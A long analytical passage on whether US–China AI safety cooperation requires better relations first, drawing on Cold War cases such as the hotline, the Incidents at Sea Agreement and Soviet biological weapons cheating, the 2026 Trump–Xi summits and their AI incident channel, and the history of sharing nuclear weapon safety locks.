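The US government's record is less encouraging. In June, infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports.

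If the lead-first view is right, American developers and officials should accept longer tests and slower releases as their lead grows. If they cite the race as a reason to avoid precautions no matter how large their lead is, the view is wrong about how they would use it. The US government could make this easier to judge by announcing in advance how many months' lead it would need before slowing down, and what safety work it would do with the time.

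## Did Cold War rivals need détente before they cooperated on safety?

Some of the best-known cases of safety cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union fall outside the two periods when their relations improved. If trust had to come before cooperation, the two countries should have started working together only after relations improved. Historians usually date the first period, détente, from 1969, when the two governments began talks on limiting nuclear missiles, to December 1979, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The second began under Gorbachev in the mid-1980s.

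| Case | Relations at the time | What they agreed | What they shared | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Getting worse | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Smallpox eradication, from 1958 | Hostile | A worldwide campaign | Vaccine, staff and field methods | Yes |
| Hotline, June 1963 | Recovering from a crisis | A direct line between the capitals | Urgent messages | Yes, in later crises |
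| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Recovering from a crisis | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Very little | Yes, but tests went on underground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | Détente | No biological weapons | Almost nothing | Not in the Soviet Union |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | Détente | Safety rules for warships and aircraft | Each side's account of incidents | Probably |
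| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Second thaw | To measure each other's nuclear tests | Instruments and data | Yes, it helped two treaties take effect |

### A plan that failed and a disease that disappeared

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of its production, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and work out the controls afterwards.

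Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb. Gromyko's would have made the Americans give up their monopoly without any way of checking what the Soviets were doing. Neither side accepted the other's plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The failure is what the trust-first view predicts, but it isn't strong evidence for it. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he might have refused even if relations had been good. The plan also tried to settle everything at once, so people who favour small agreements can also cite its failure as evidence for their view.

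The campaign to eradicate smallpox began when US-Soviet relations were poor. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate the disease. The launch of Sputnik had alarmed Americans the year before, and that November the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin. The WHO's members adopted the proposal in 1959. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and from 1967 an American, D. A. Henderson, led a much larger campaign in which Soviet and American experts worked together. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

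The United States and the Soviet Union were still a long way from trusting each other when they cooperated on smallpox, although Stalin's death in 1953 had eased tensions somewhat and the Soviet Union had only recently returned to the WHO after boycotting it for years. They didn't need trust because every vaccination was useful whatever the other side did. Smallpox is therefore a good precedent for sharing warnings about AI, but not for holding back a model in the hope that a rival will do the same.

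### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. During the crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. When Israel attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the area only to help the ship.

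The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a complete ban since 1958 but couldn't agree on inspections. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. They settled for a ban on the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's borders. Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both kept testing underground for more than 25 years. China, which had not signed, carried out its first atmospheric test in 1964 and its last in 1980.

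The hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty both came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis and several years before détente, so fear seems a better explanation for them than trust. But fear didn't always lead to cooperation. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Kennedy and Khrushchev each still hoped to get his way, the Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing that had lasted almost three years. The Cuban crisis may have had a different effect because it frightened both leaders about the same thing, a war that neither wanted and that they might not be able to stop.

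### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. In May 1967, an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on consecutive days. The United States proposed safety talks in April 1968. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, and the two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972.

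The U.S.–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals, and banned them from simulating attacks or shining lights on another ship's bridge (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The two navies also met every year to go over complaints. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staff negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, and the United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. The Americans also rejected a Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances between ships, partly because it would have made spying harder, so each navy kept most of its freedom to watch the other.

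Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three reasons for the agreement: fear that an incident could escalate, the growing similarity between the two sides' surveillance, and early détente. They think fear of escalation probably mattered most. The naval historian David Winkler gives more specific Soviet motives in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). A Soviet captain told an American delegate that his navy had put young officers in charge of its new ships and worried that some lacked the necessary maturity and skill. The Soviet navy also gained prestige at home, since no other Soviet service had such a relationship with its American counterpart.

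The agreement's effect on safety at sea is hard to measure. Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, citing a 2009 article by a retired American admiral. But Redden and Saunders report that incidents dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before any agreement, and then rose again in 1970. If the later drop was measured from a bad year, it could partly reflect the same kind of fluctuation.

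The available counts are also inconsistent. In *Incidents at Sea*, his review of Winkler's 2017 book, Bogart says the book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972. That is about nine a year, so the figure of 100 a year must include far less serious events. The book lists more than 300 incidents since 1972, but these include encounters with China. We can't tell from any of these numbers how much the agreement reduced the danger.

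Particular episodes are better evidence. Pedrozo notes that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war without a serious incident. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet navy interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how the United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped.

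The annual meetings continued after détente ended. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, American officials accused the Soviets of breaking the rules six times in eight days around one ship. The Pentagon considered postponing that year's meeting, but a legal adviser argued that the United States should use it to complain. The Americans flew to Moscow two weeks later but declined to attend extravagant social events outside the city, according to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). His dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that the navies' own channel changed their behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did. Some confrontations still occurred, such as in February 1988, when two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea.

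The meetings also produced some trust. Before the first meeting, in 1973, an American airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When the Soviet admiral asked where it was, his American host, Vice Admiral Weinel, said his people hadn't finished searching it. The answer was untrue, but the Soviet admiral spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

A similar arrangement between the United States and China achieved much less. The two countries agreed in 1998 to consult on safety at sea, but in April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010) finds no sign that the agreement helped to prevent the collision or resolve the dispute.

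Redden and Saunders think the rules were good enough and that China sometimes chose to ignore them. China considered American surveillance near its coast illegitimate and hoped that risky encounters would discourage it. The Soviet Union had spied off American coasts itself, so it gained as much as the United States from making surveillance safe. In 2012 China could do little such surveillance. Warmer relations would not have removed that difference in interests.

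### Measuring each other's bombs

The Joint Verification Experiment is the clearest case of cooperation after a thaw. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it, partly because officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from how much the ground shakes at a distance. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the shaking than the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A formula based on Nevada tests would therefore overestimate the size of Soviet explosions, and the United States might wrongly accuse the Soviets of cheating.

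In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion at its own site while the other's scientists measured it. The American team lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened showed the explosion's power. The scientists could compare this figure with the distant seismic readings and correct their formulas. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control progress. In 1990 the two sides signed new rules for checking compliance with the 1974 treaty and a related one from 1976, and both finally took effect.

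The experiment came eight months after the INF Treaty, when relations were better than they had been for years. Neither government would probably have let the other's scientists into a nuclear test site in 1962 or 1983. But some of the groundwork was older. In 1986, more than a year before the treaty, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and set up seismometers near the test site in Kazakhstan.

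### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, six weeks before the naval agreement. The convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It took effect in 1975, but by then Soviet leaders had begun a large secret expansion of their weapons programme. Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug business, ran much of the programme and came to employ tens of thousands of people.

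In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The West learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The programme had continued under Gorbachev while he was making the concessions that won him so much trust in the West.

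The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. This helps explain how the Soviets could cheat for so long with so few consequences. In the version of the trust game with monitoring, a player who cheats gains overall if the cheating stays hidden for more than half of the agreement. The Soviet cheating stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years.

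The lack of inspections may also have made the Soviets more suspicious. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, once a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his 1999 book *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues didn't believe it and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. If Soviet scientists could have visited the old American laboratories, officials who wanted a bigger Soviet programme would have had a weaker argument.

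The lack of verification doesn't explain why the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons, since the United States could have cheated just as easily and there is no good evidence that it kept an offensive programme. Some Soviet scientists feared falling behind in the new field of genetic engineering, and military funding was a way to catch up. Secrecy within the government also meant that few people could object.

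It is also unclear whether inspectors would have caught the Soviets. A factory that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and staff can clean the equipment before a visit. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Soviet sites and saw much that made them suspicious, but their hosts denied everything. UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers, yet they took four years to get the government to admit, in 1995, that it had made biological weapons. Inspections would probably have made cheating riskier and more expensive without ruling it out.

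Cooperation against smallpox didn't prevent the cheating either, and may have aided it. According to Alibek, a Soviet medical team helping to fight the disease in India collected the strain that the Soviet military chose for its smallpox weapon.

The same leaders signed the convention and the naval agreement in the same spring, so the state of relations can't explain why only the naval agreement worked. A more likely explanation is that violations of the naval agreement were easier to detect. A captain can see a ship that comes too close, and his navy can complain at the next meeting or retaliate the following day. A country can't respond to a secret laboratory in another country until somebody leaks its existence or defects.

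### Three ways to read the record

One interpretation is that détente caused the cooperation. The 1988 experiment fits this best. The naval agreement fits it partly, since it was one of several agreements that Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted ready for their summit. The hotline, the test ban and the smallpox campaign came too early for détente to have caused them. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a country can sign an agreement during a thaw without changing what it does.

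Alternatively, a frightening crisis may have caused both the cooperation and the thaw. This explanation fits 1963 well and partly fits the naval agreement, although the fear there came from years of near misses rather than one event. An Air University review of Winkler's work says that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as in spite of it. But no crisis prompted the smallpox campaign, and the Berlin crisis made cooperation worse.

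The remaining reading is that small agreements built the trust that détente later needed. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, observes that détente itself began with incremental steps, such as Nixon's early support for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only months after Soviet troops had crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia. The hotline, the test ban and the American seismometers in Kazakhstan also fit this reading. But it is hard to prove, because leaders who already want better relations are the most likely to sign small agreements.

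Cause and effect also ran in both directions. In *Arms Control and Disarmament*, Burns quotes Gorbachev as saying that the arms race was both a result and a cause of the Cold War. The cases influenced one another too, because officials who had negotiated one treaty often worked on the next. And people who write about cooperation tend to remember the proposals that succeeded. One that failed was President Eisenhower's 1955 suggestion that the two countries let each other's aircraft photograph their military sites. He made it at the Geneva summit, one of the warmest moments of the decade, and Khrushchev dismissed it as spying.

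These seven cases can settle little about whether good relations made cooperation more likely. Five of them changed what the rivals did, and two of those five came during détente (1969–79) or the second thaw (1986–89). Those periods cover 15 of the 44 years from 1946 to 1989, so if good relations made no difference, two or more of the five successes would still fall in them about 55% of the time. But some historians date the start of a thaw to 1963. Counting that year puts four of the five successes in good years, and four or more would fall there by chance only about 6% of the time. The result therefore depends on how one year is classified. The calculation also treats the hotline and the test ban as independent, although they were related.

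The rivals fought smallpox together, installed the hotline and stopped atmospheric tests without détente, so détente can't be a condition for all cooperation on safety. The evidence fits a narrower version of the trust-first view better. Baruch's plan needed foreign inspectors when relations were bad, and it failed. In 1963 the negotiators got a treaty by giving up on inspections. Foreign experts entered missile bases and nuclear test sites only during the second thaw. Even while relations are bad, rivals may be able to exchange warnings and follow rules that each can check from outside, but they need better relations before they let each other's experts inspect their sites.

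### How AI differs

In most of these cases, the governments that signed an agreement also controlled the people who had to carry it out. Admirals gave orders to captains, and the weapons laboratories worked for the state. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, contrasts nuclear weapons and space exploration with frontier AI, where private companies do most of the work with little government oversight. A president who promises that American developers will test their models still has to get the developers to do it. Pedrozo saw a similar problem at sea. He opposed a naval agreement with China partly because fishing boats and civilian government ships did most of the harassing, and an agreement between navies wouldn't have covered them.

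AI software is also much easier to copy and hide than a warship. The large sites that train frontier models are harder to hide, so a limit on training is a little like the test ban, which each side could check from a distance. But someone can copy a finished model's weights onto a few storage drives without anyone outside noticing. Rules about finished models are therefore closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, where the dangerous material was small, could multiply and looked much like material for ordinary medicine.

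AI is also commercially valuable. No company lost customers when the superpowers stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere, and the naval rules cost shipping firms nothing. Commercial competition gives AI developers a reason to lobby against a safety agreement even when both militaries would accept it. But developers also want to sell to banks and hospitals, which need reliable models, so they have a reason to adopt some safety standards regardless of relations between Washington and Beijing.

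## What the three US–China summits of 2026 produced on AI

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The terms they announced do not require any developer to test a model or delay a release. The two governments already had one agreement, on nuclear weapons, from Joe Biden's presidency.

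### The nuclear agreement of 2024

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Peru. The White House announced that both sides wanted any decision to use nuclear weapons to stay under "human control", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described it as the two governments' only concrete understanding on AI.

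The agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still help detect incoming missiles, and a president with a few minutes to respond would depend heavily on its output. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. In May 2026 he suggested that the two countries agree on red lines for such systems and extend the 2024 principle to Britain, France and Russia, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese opinion.

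The principle gave neither country a way to check whether the other was following it. It probably changed little, since each government already had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge. The official talks on AI risks that had begun in Geneva earlier in 2024 then lapsed.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to Geopolitechs, the White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in television interviews.

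Guo didn't say what the dialogue would cover. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would work out a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested something broader, saying the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". An agreement on non-state actors would be easier to reach, because neither government would have to give up anything it wants to do itself.

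Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about four months. In that time, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their tools had breached other companies' systems.

While they waited, people in both countries discussed what Washington would gain from the talks. Former American officials said the talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans wanted to talk because they feared losing the AI race, and expected Washington to tighten its technology controls anyway (Asia Times, 2026). The American argument probably helped win support for the talks in Washington, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it a reason to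 send people who would reveal little.

### Washington, September 2026

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent proposed the incident channel there, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The talks did not cover chip export controls, which Sheehan and the Brookings commentators had wanted kept out.

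Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. Afterward, each government published its own account of the results. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same two results and puts the next round in November. Because both governments announced them, these are the best-documented commitments of the year.

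The White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement calls it artificial intelligence throughout. Two days later Guo was still talking about an AI dialogue, Xinhua reported. The name itself hardly matters, but the two countries evidently still need a dialogue on terminology, which Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, had listed among the first things they should do.

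### How the incident channel could help

Xiao warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. The channel is meant to address this danger. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the computers of a Chinese power grid, and Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose they also believe that Washington would send a warning after 80% of accidents, but after only 20% of attacks, as a trick. If a warning arrives, their estimate of the chance of an attack should fall from 50% to 20%.

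If no warning arrives, the chance rises to 80%. Once a channel exists, silence looks suspicious, even if American officials are silent only because they haven't heard about the accident. That could easily happen, because American developers report incidents to their government voluntarily. The channel will work better if both governments can quickly find out what their own companies' systems have done.

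It also needs a little trust. If Chinese officials believed that Washington would send a warning just as often after an attack as after an accident, they couldn't use the warning to distinguish one from the other. The Cold War hotline had the same limitation, but Johnson still found it useful in 1967, perhaps because the Soviets could compare what he said about American aircraft with what they saw the aircraft do. A network intrusion is harder to observe, so the sender may have to provide technical evidence, such as a record of the agent's actions.

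The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted this in September, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gap on 17 November. It was also unclear what would happen after an alert. The definition of a control incident that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October excludes cases where an attacker has tricked an agent. If the United States used that definition for the channel, it would not have to warn China when criminals hijacked an American agent and sent it into a Chinese hospital's network, though China would presumably want that warning.

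### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC News afterwards that they both thought it was good to have at least minimal guardrails for AI. When asked what the minimal level was, he said they had not got into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish such guardrails, which is more than Trump described. In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

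The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement, on military AI. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways, and they don't mean quite the same thing:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

Under the first version, a drone could not choose a target by itself, but under the third, a general could order the operation and leave every later decision to the drones. Being "involved" may also be weaker than the "human control" of 2024, because someone who approves a machine's recommendation without time to examine it is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

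The agreement could still be important because it extends a rule about nuclear weapons to conventional warfare, where armies are more likely to use AI. But these details come from Bessent's account. Xi's call for human control is consistent with all three versions, so it doesn't show which one China accepted.

### The November session and the Miami summit

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. This would be the first time the new dialogue had been used to share safety knowledge that bears directly on how developers work. The session was still due a week later, and it is unclear whether it took place before the end of the month or, if it did, who attended. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen is unlikely to have replaced it, since they left "minimal" undefined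 and probably did not go into enough detail to compare testing methods.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there. It does not list AI as a topic, though the summit would be an obvious occasion to report on the dialogue or set a date for the next round.

### Trade, armies and chips in the same months

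Relations had improved in some respects. After the Beijing summit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the goal as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In September the two presidents extended their trade truce by two months, into January 2027. They also kept working to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side, mostly products neither government considers sensitive, such as food and holiday decorations.

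The closest the two governments came to military détente was agreeing in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News reported the agreement, citing the Chinese foreign ministry's statement. The memorandum, which they had not yet signed, would be a confidence-building measure like the Cold War hotline. It wouldn't reduce either side's forces or move them away from Taiwan.

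On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Until then, Chinese developers that couldn't import the chips might still rent remote access to them in data centres abroad. The new rules also cover chips in those data centres. Bessent said that this remote access "has been curtailed".

China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own chips, although he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, Washington would get little by offering more H200s in exchange for safety commitments. Access to better chips, or to rented computing power, might be worth more to Beijing.

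On the day the rules came out, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains would affect the summit. She criticised closed and exclusive groups but said the two sides were in contact about the meeting, according to China News Service (2026). The summit went ahead, with hand-holding and a brief hug. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

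### What the two governments have signed, shared and changed

The summits produced mainly announcements. The table lists the main ones and, for each, evidence that would show it was having an effect.

| Commitment | Who has described it | Evidence that it was working |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a dialogue on AI | Both governments | Regular sessions with technical experts |
| Set up an incident channel | Both governments | A prompt warning about a real incident |
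| Exchange testing practices | Bessent, as an expectation | Testers in one country using a method from the other |
| Have minimal guardrails | Trump | A definition |
| Keep humans involved in major military operations | Bessent | Matching rules in both armed forces |

The only recorded session in which the two governments may have shared information about AI took place in New York, where officials also discussed tariffs and investment. Neither government has said what the officials told each other about AI. They may have learned something useful, but they were mainly trade negotiators and had a lot of other business.

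The agreements placed no new restrictions on developers in either country. Some developers have become more careful, as when Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to finish its safety evaluations, but the summits didn't require this. The American chip rules probably changed more in practice than the safety talks did, because the rules limit what Chinese companies can rent.

It would be unfair to expect much more after six months. The Soviet Union took two and a half years to accept the American proposal for talks on incidents at sea, while China accepted the AI incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal. But the naval talks led to an agreement that set rules for captains, and the AI channel still lacks even a public definition of an incident.

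### Did better relations lead to the talks?

These events give some support to the view that easing the rivalry should come first. The trade truce of late 2025 came before the agreement to talk about AI, and there was most activity when relations between the two presidents were warmest. Guo described the AI dialogue as part of building a stable relationship between the two countries. If Beijing values the dialogue mainly for that reason, a collapse of the truce could end it too, especially as the first session took place within the trade talks.

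But the military rivalry had hardly eased when the talks began, and fear of AI may explain their timing as well as friendlier relations do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April, a month before the Beijing summit. Bessent mentioned Mythos's jump in ability in the same interview where he discussed the planned talks. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, also cited Mythos in May when it argued that the risks of AI had become a global problem. The truce and Mythos both came before the agreement, so their timing doesn't show which mattered more.

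The chip rules are better evidence for narrow cooperation. Three days after the new restrictions, the presidents met and apparently agreed on a rule for military AI, which suggests that the two countries can discuss AI without first improving their relations in general. It is harder to tell how much the restrictions hurt cooperation. China may have been willing to offer more, or may respond later by sending less knowledgeable people to the dialogue.

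Friendly meetings are also a poor measure of trust. Trump spoke of a "very special relationship" with Xi, while Bessent said he approached relations with China from "a very realistic point of view". Almost everything the two countries agreed on requires so little of them that a government planning to cheat would agree to it too. In Kydd's terms, these are small concessions that reveal little. The other side would learn more from the first warning sent through the incident channel than from another summit, because the sender would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its rival.

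Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that the two countries will go much further. She said after the September summit that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Trump had said that month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

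Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, is more hopeful. He sees the working groups, military contacts and crisis mechanisms agreed in September as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship. Kreps and Wang could both be right, because officials can stay in regular contact without taking the kind of joint action she has in mind.

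In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai set out conditions that may determine how useful the dialogue becomes. She supports exchanging incident reports and model evaluation methods, but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian cloud services. Six months later, the new American rules restricted rented computing. An American delegation that brings NIST's testing methods to the next session will probably get a better hearing if it also asks how Chinese regulators test models.

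## Can safety knowledge be shared without strengthening a rival?

If American officials share their testing methods at the next session of the AI dialogue, they could help Chinese developers make their models safer, but perhaps also more capable. The United States has faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied four cases in which it considered helping another country protect its arsenal against accidents and unauthorised use.

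### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

The best-known technology in Ding's study is the permissive action link, which Bellovin (2004) describes as a combination lock for a nuclear weapon. Nobody can set the weapon off without the right code. The United States first wanted these locks because it kept weapons in allied countries and worried that an ally might use one. The locks also protect against terrorists and against American soldiers who act without orders.

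An early lock for nuclear weapons was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code. An American could explain the main idea to a Soviet scientist in a sentence or two: put a switch where it blocks the firing signal, and keep the code from the people who handle the weapon. A country that could build a bomb could work out the rest, and the explanation would reveal nothing important about American bombs.

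Advanced locks are much harder to share. They take longer codes and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Their designers also built them deep into the weapon so that a thief couldn't wire around them. An engineer can't explain that protection without explaining the surrounding parts of the weapon, which could help a rival improve its own bombs or look for weaknesses in American ones. Much of the skill is also tacit, so drawings alone wouldn't convey it.

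| Country and years | What it might have received | Contact between weapons engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple locks | Little | The United States shared the basic idea |
| China, 1990–99 | Advanced locks | Some, mostly on other subjects | It did not share them |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Advanced locks | Very little | It did not share them |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Advanced methods for protecting warheads | Regular | It shared them |

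President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. The idea could also have reached Moscow through the Pugwash conferences on nuclear dangers, where American and Soviet scientists were meeting.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani bomb, but they still didn't share advanced locks for the weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had instead spent almost $100 million on aid such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and training for guards. The Pakistanis also hesitated because they feared that American locks might contain a hidden off switch.

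The United States and Russia signed an agreement in December 1994 to exchange information on the safety and security of nuclear warheads. Their weapons laboratories then worked together for years.

Ding concluded that a leading state can share a simple safety technology by passing on the idea, but that a complex one requires regular contact between engineers. The engineers have to work together long enough to pass on what they can't write down, and trust each other enough to discuss equipment closely connected to secret designs.

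### Did contact make the difference?

Only three of the four cases involved complex technology, and the United States shared it in one of those three. Even if contact made no difference, there was a one-in-three chance that the one successful transfer would go to the country with the most contact.

Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes both programmes from the inside in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Helping Russia gave away less than helping China, because the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China about 45. American scientists met the Russians as equals, while the Chinese had more to learn. Helping Russia also seemed more urgent, because the Soviet Union had just collapsed and Washington feared that someone would steal Russian weapons or material. Hecker expected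 to find similar turmoil in China's nuclear facilities but didn't.

Governments also decide which engineers may meet, and a government that is willing to share will allow more contact, so contact could be partly a result of the decision to share. The Chinese case suggests this. When Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982, the Chinese asked for help with coded locks. Agnew supported the idea, but the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. That reason looks weak, since the treaty bans helping countries to make nuclear weapons in order to prevent new nuclear powers, and China had been a nuclear power since 1964. Contact grew over the next twelve years, but Washington still didn't share the locks.

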